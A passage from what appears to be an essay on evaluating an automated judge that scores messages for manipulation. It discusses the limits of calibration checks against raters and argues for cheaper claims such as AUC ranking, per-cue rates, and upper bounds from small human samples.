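Passing this check would not establish that a message scored at 80% is manipulative. If 5% of raters who see only the text object to message B, a score of 5% is right, even though the commission is still hidden. If accurate fraud warnings alarm a third of readers, a score of 33% for message C is also right, although the bank has done nothing wrong. Passing a check against informed experts' judgements would come closer to showing that a message meets the chosen definition. But someone who rejects the definition would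 have no reason to accept the verdict, and the experts would know only the facts the team had found.

Nor would the study show harm, because nobody in it acts on the messages.

### Cheaper claims

Many users of a judge only need it to rank messages, not to give a calibrated probability. A team of moderators who can read 200 messages a day, for example, needs the most suspicious ones at the top. AUC measures how well the judge ranks messages, and estimating it takes far fewer labels than checking calibration. With 100 positive and 100 negative messages and an AUC of about 0.8, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.06. AUC also stays the same under any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order. It doesn't show how many of the top 200 messages are manipulative, but the moderators will find that out by reading them.

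A developer can also report how often each cue appears, such as "4% of replies contain an appeal to guilt, by this definition", without having to decide whether every guilt appeal is manipulative. The judge's errors still need to be corrected separately for each cue, because the judge may detect guilt appeals well but exaggerated fears badly. For a very rare cue, a modest human check can set a useful upper limit on the rate. If people read 300 randomly chosen replies and find no false promises, the true rate is probably below 1%.
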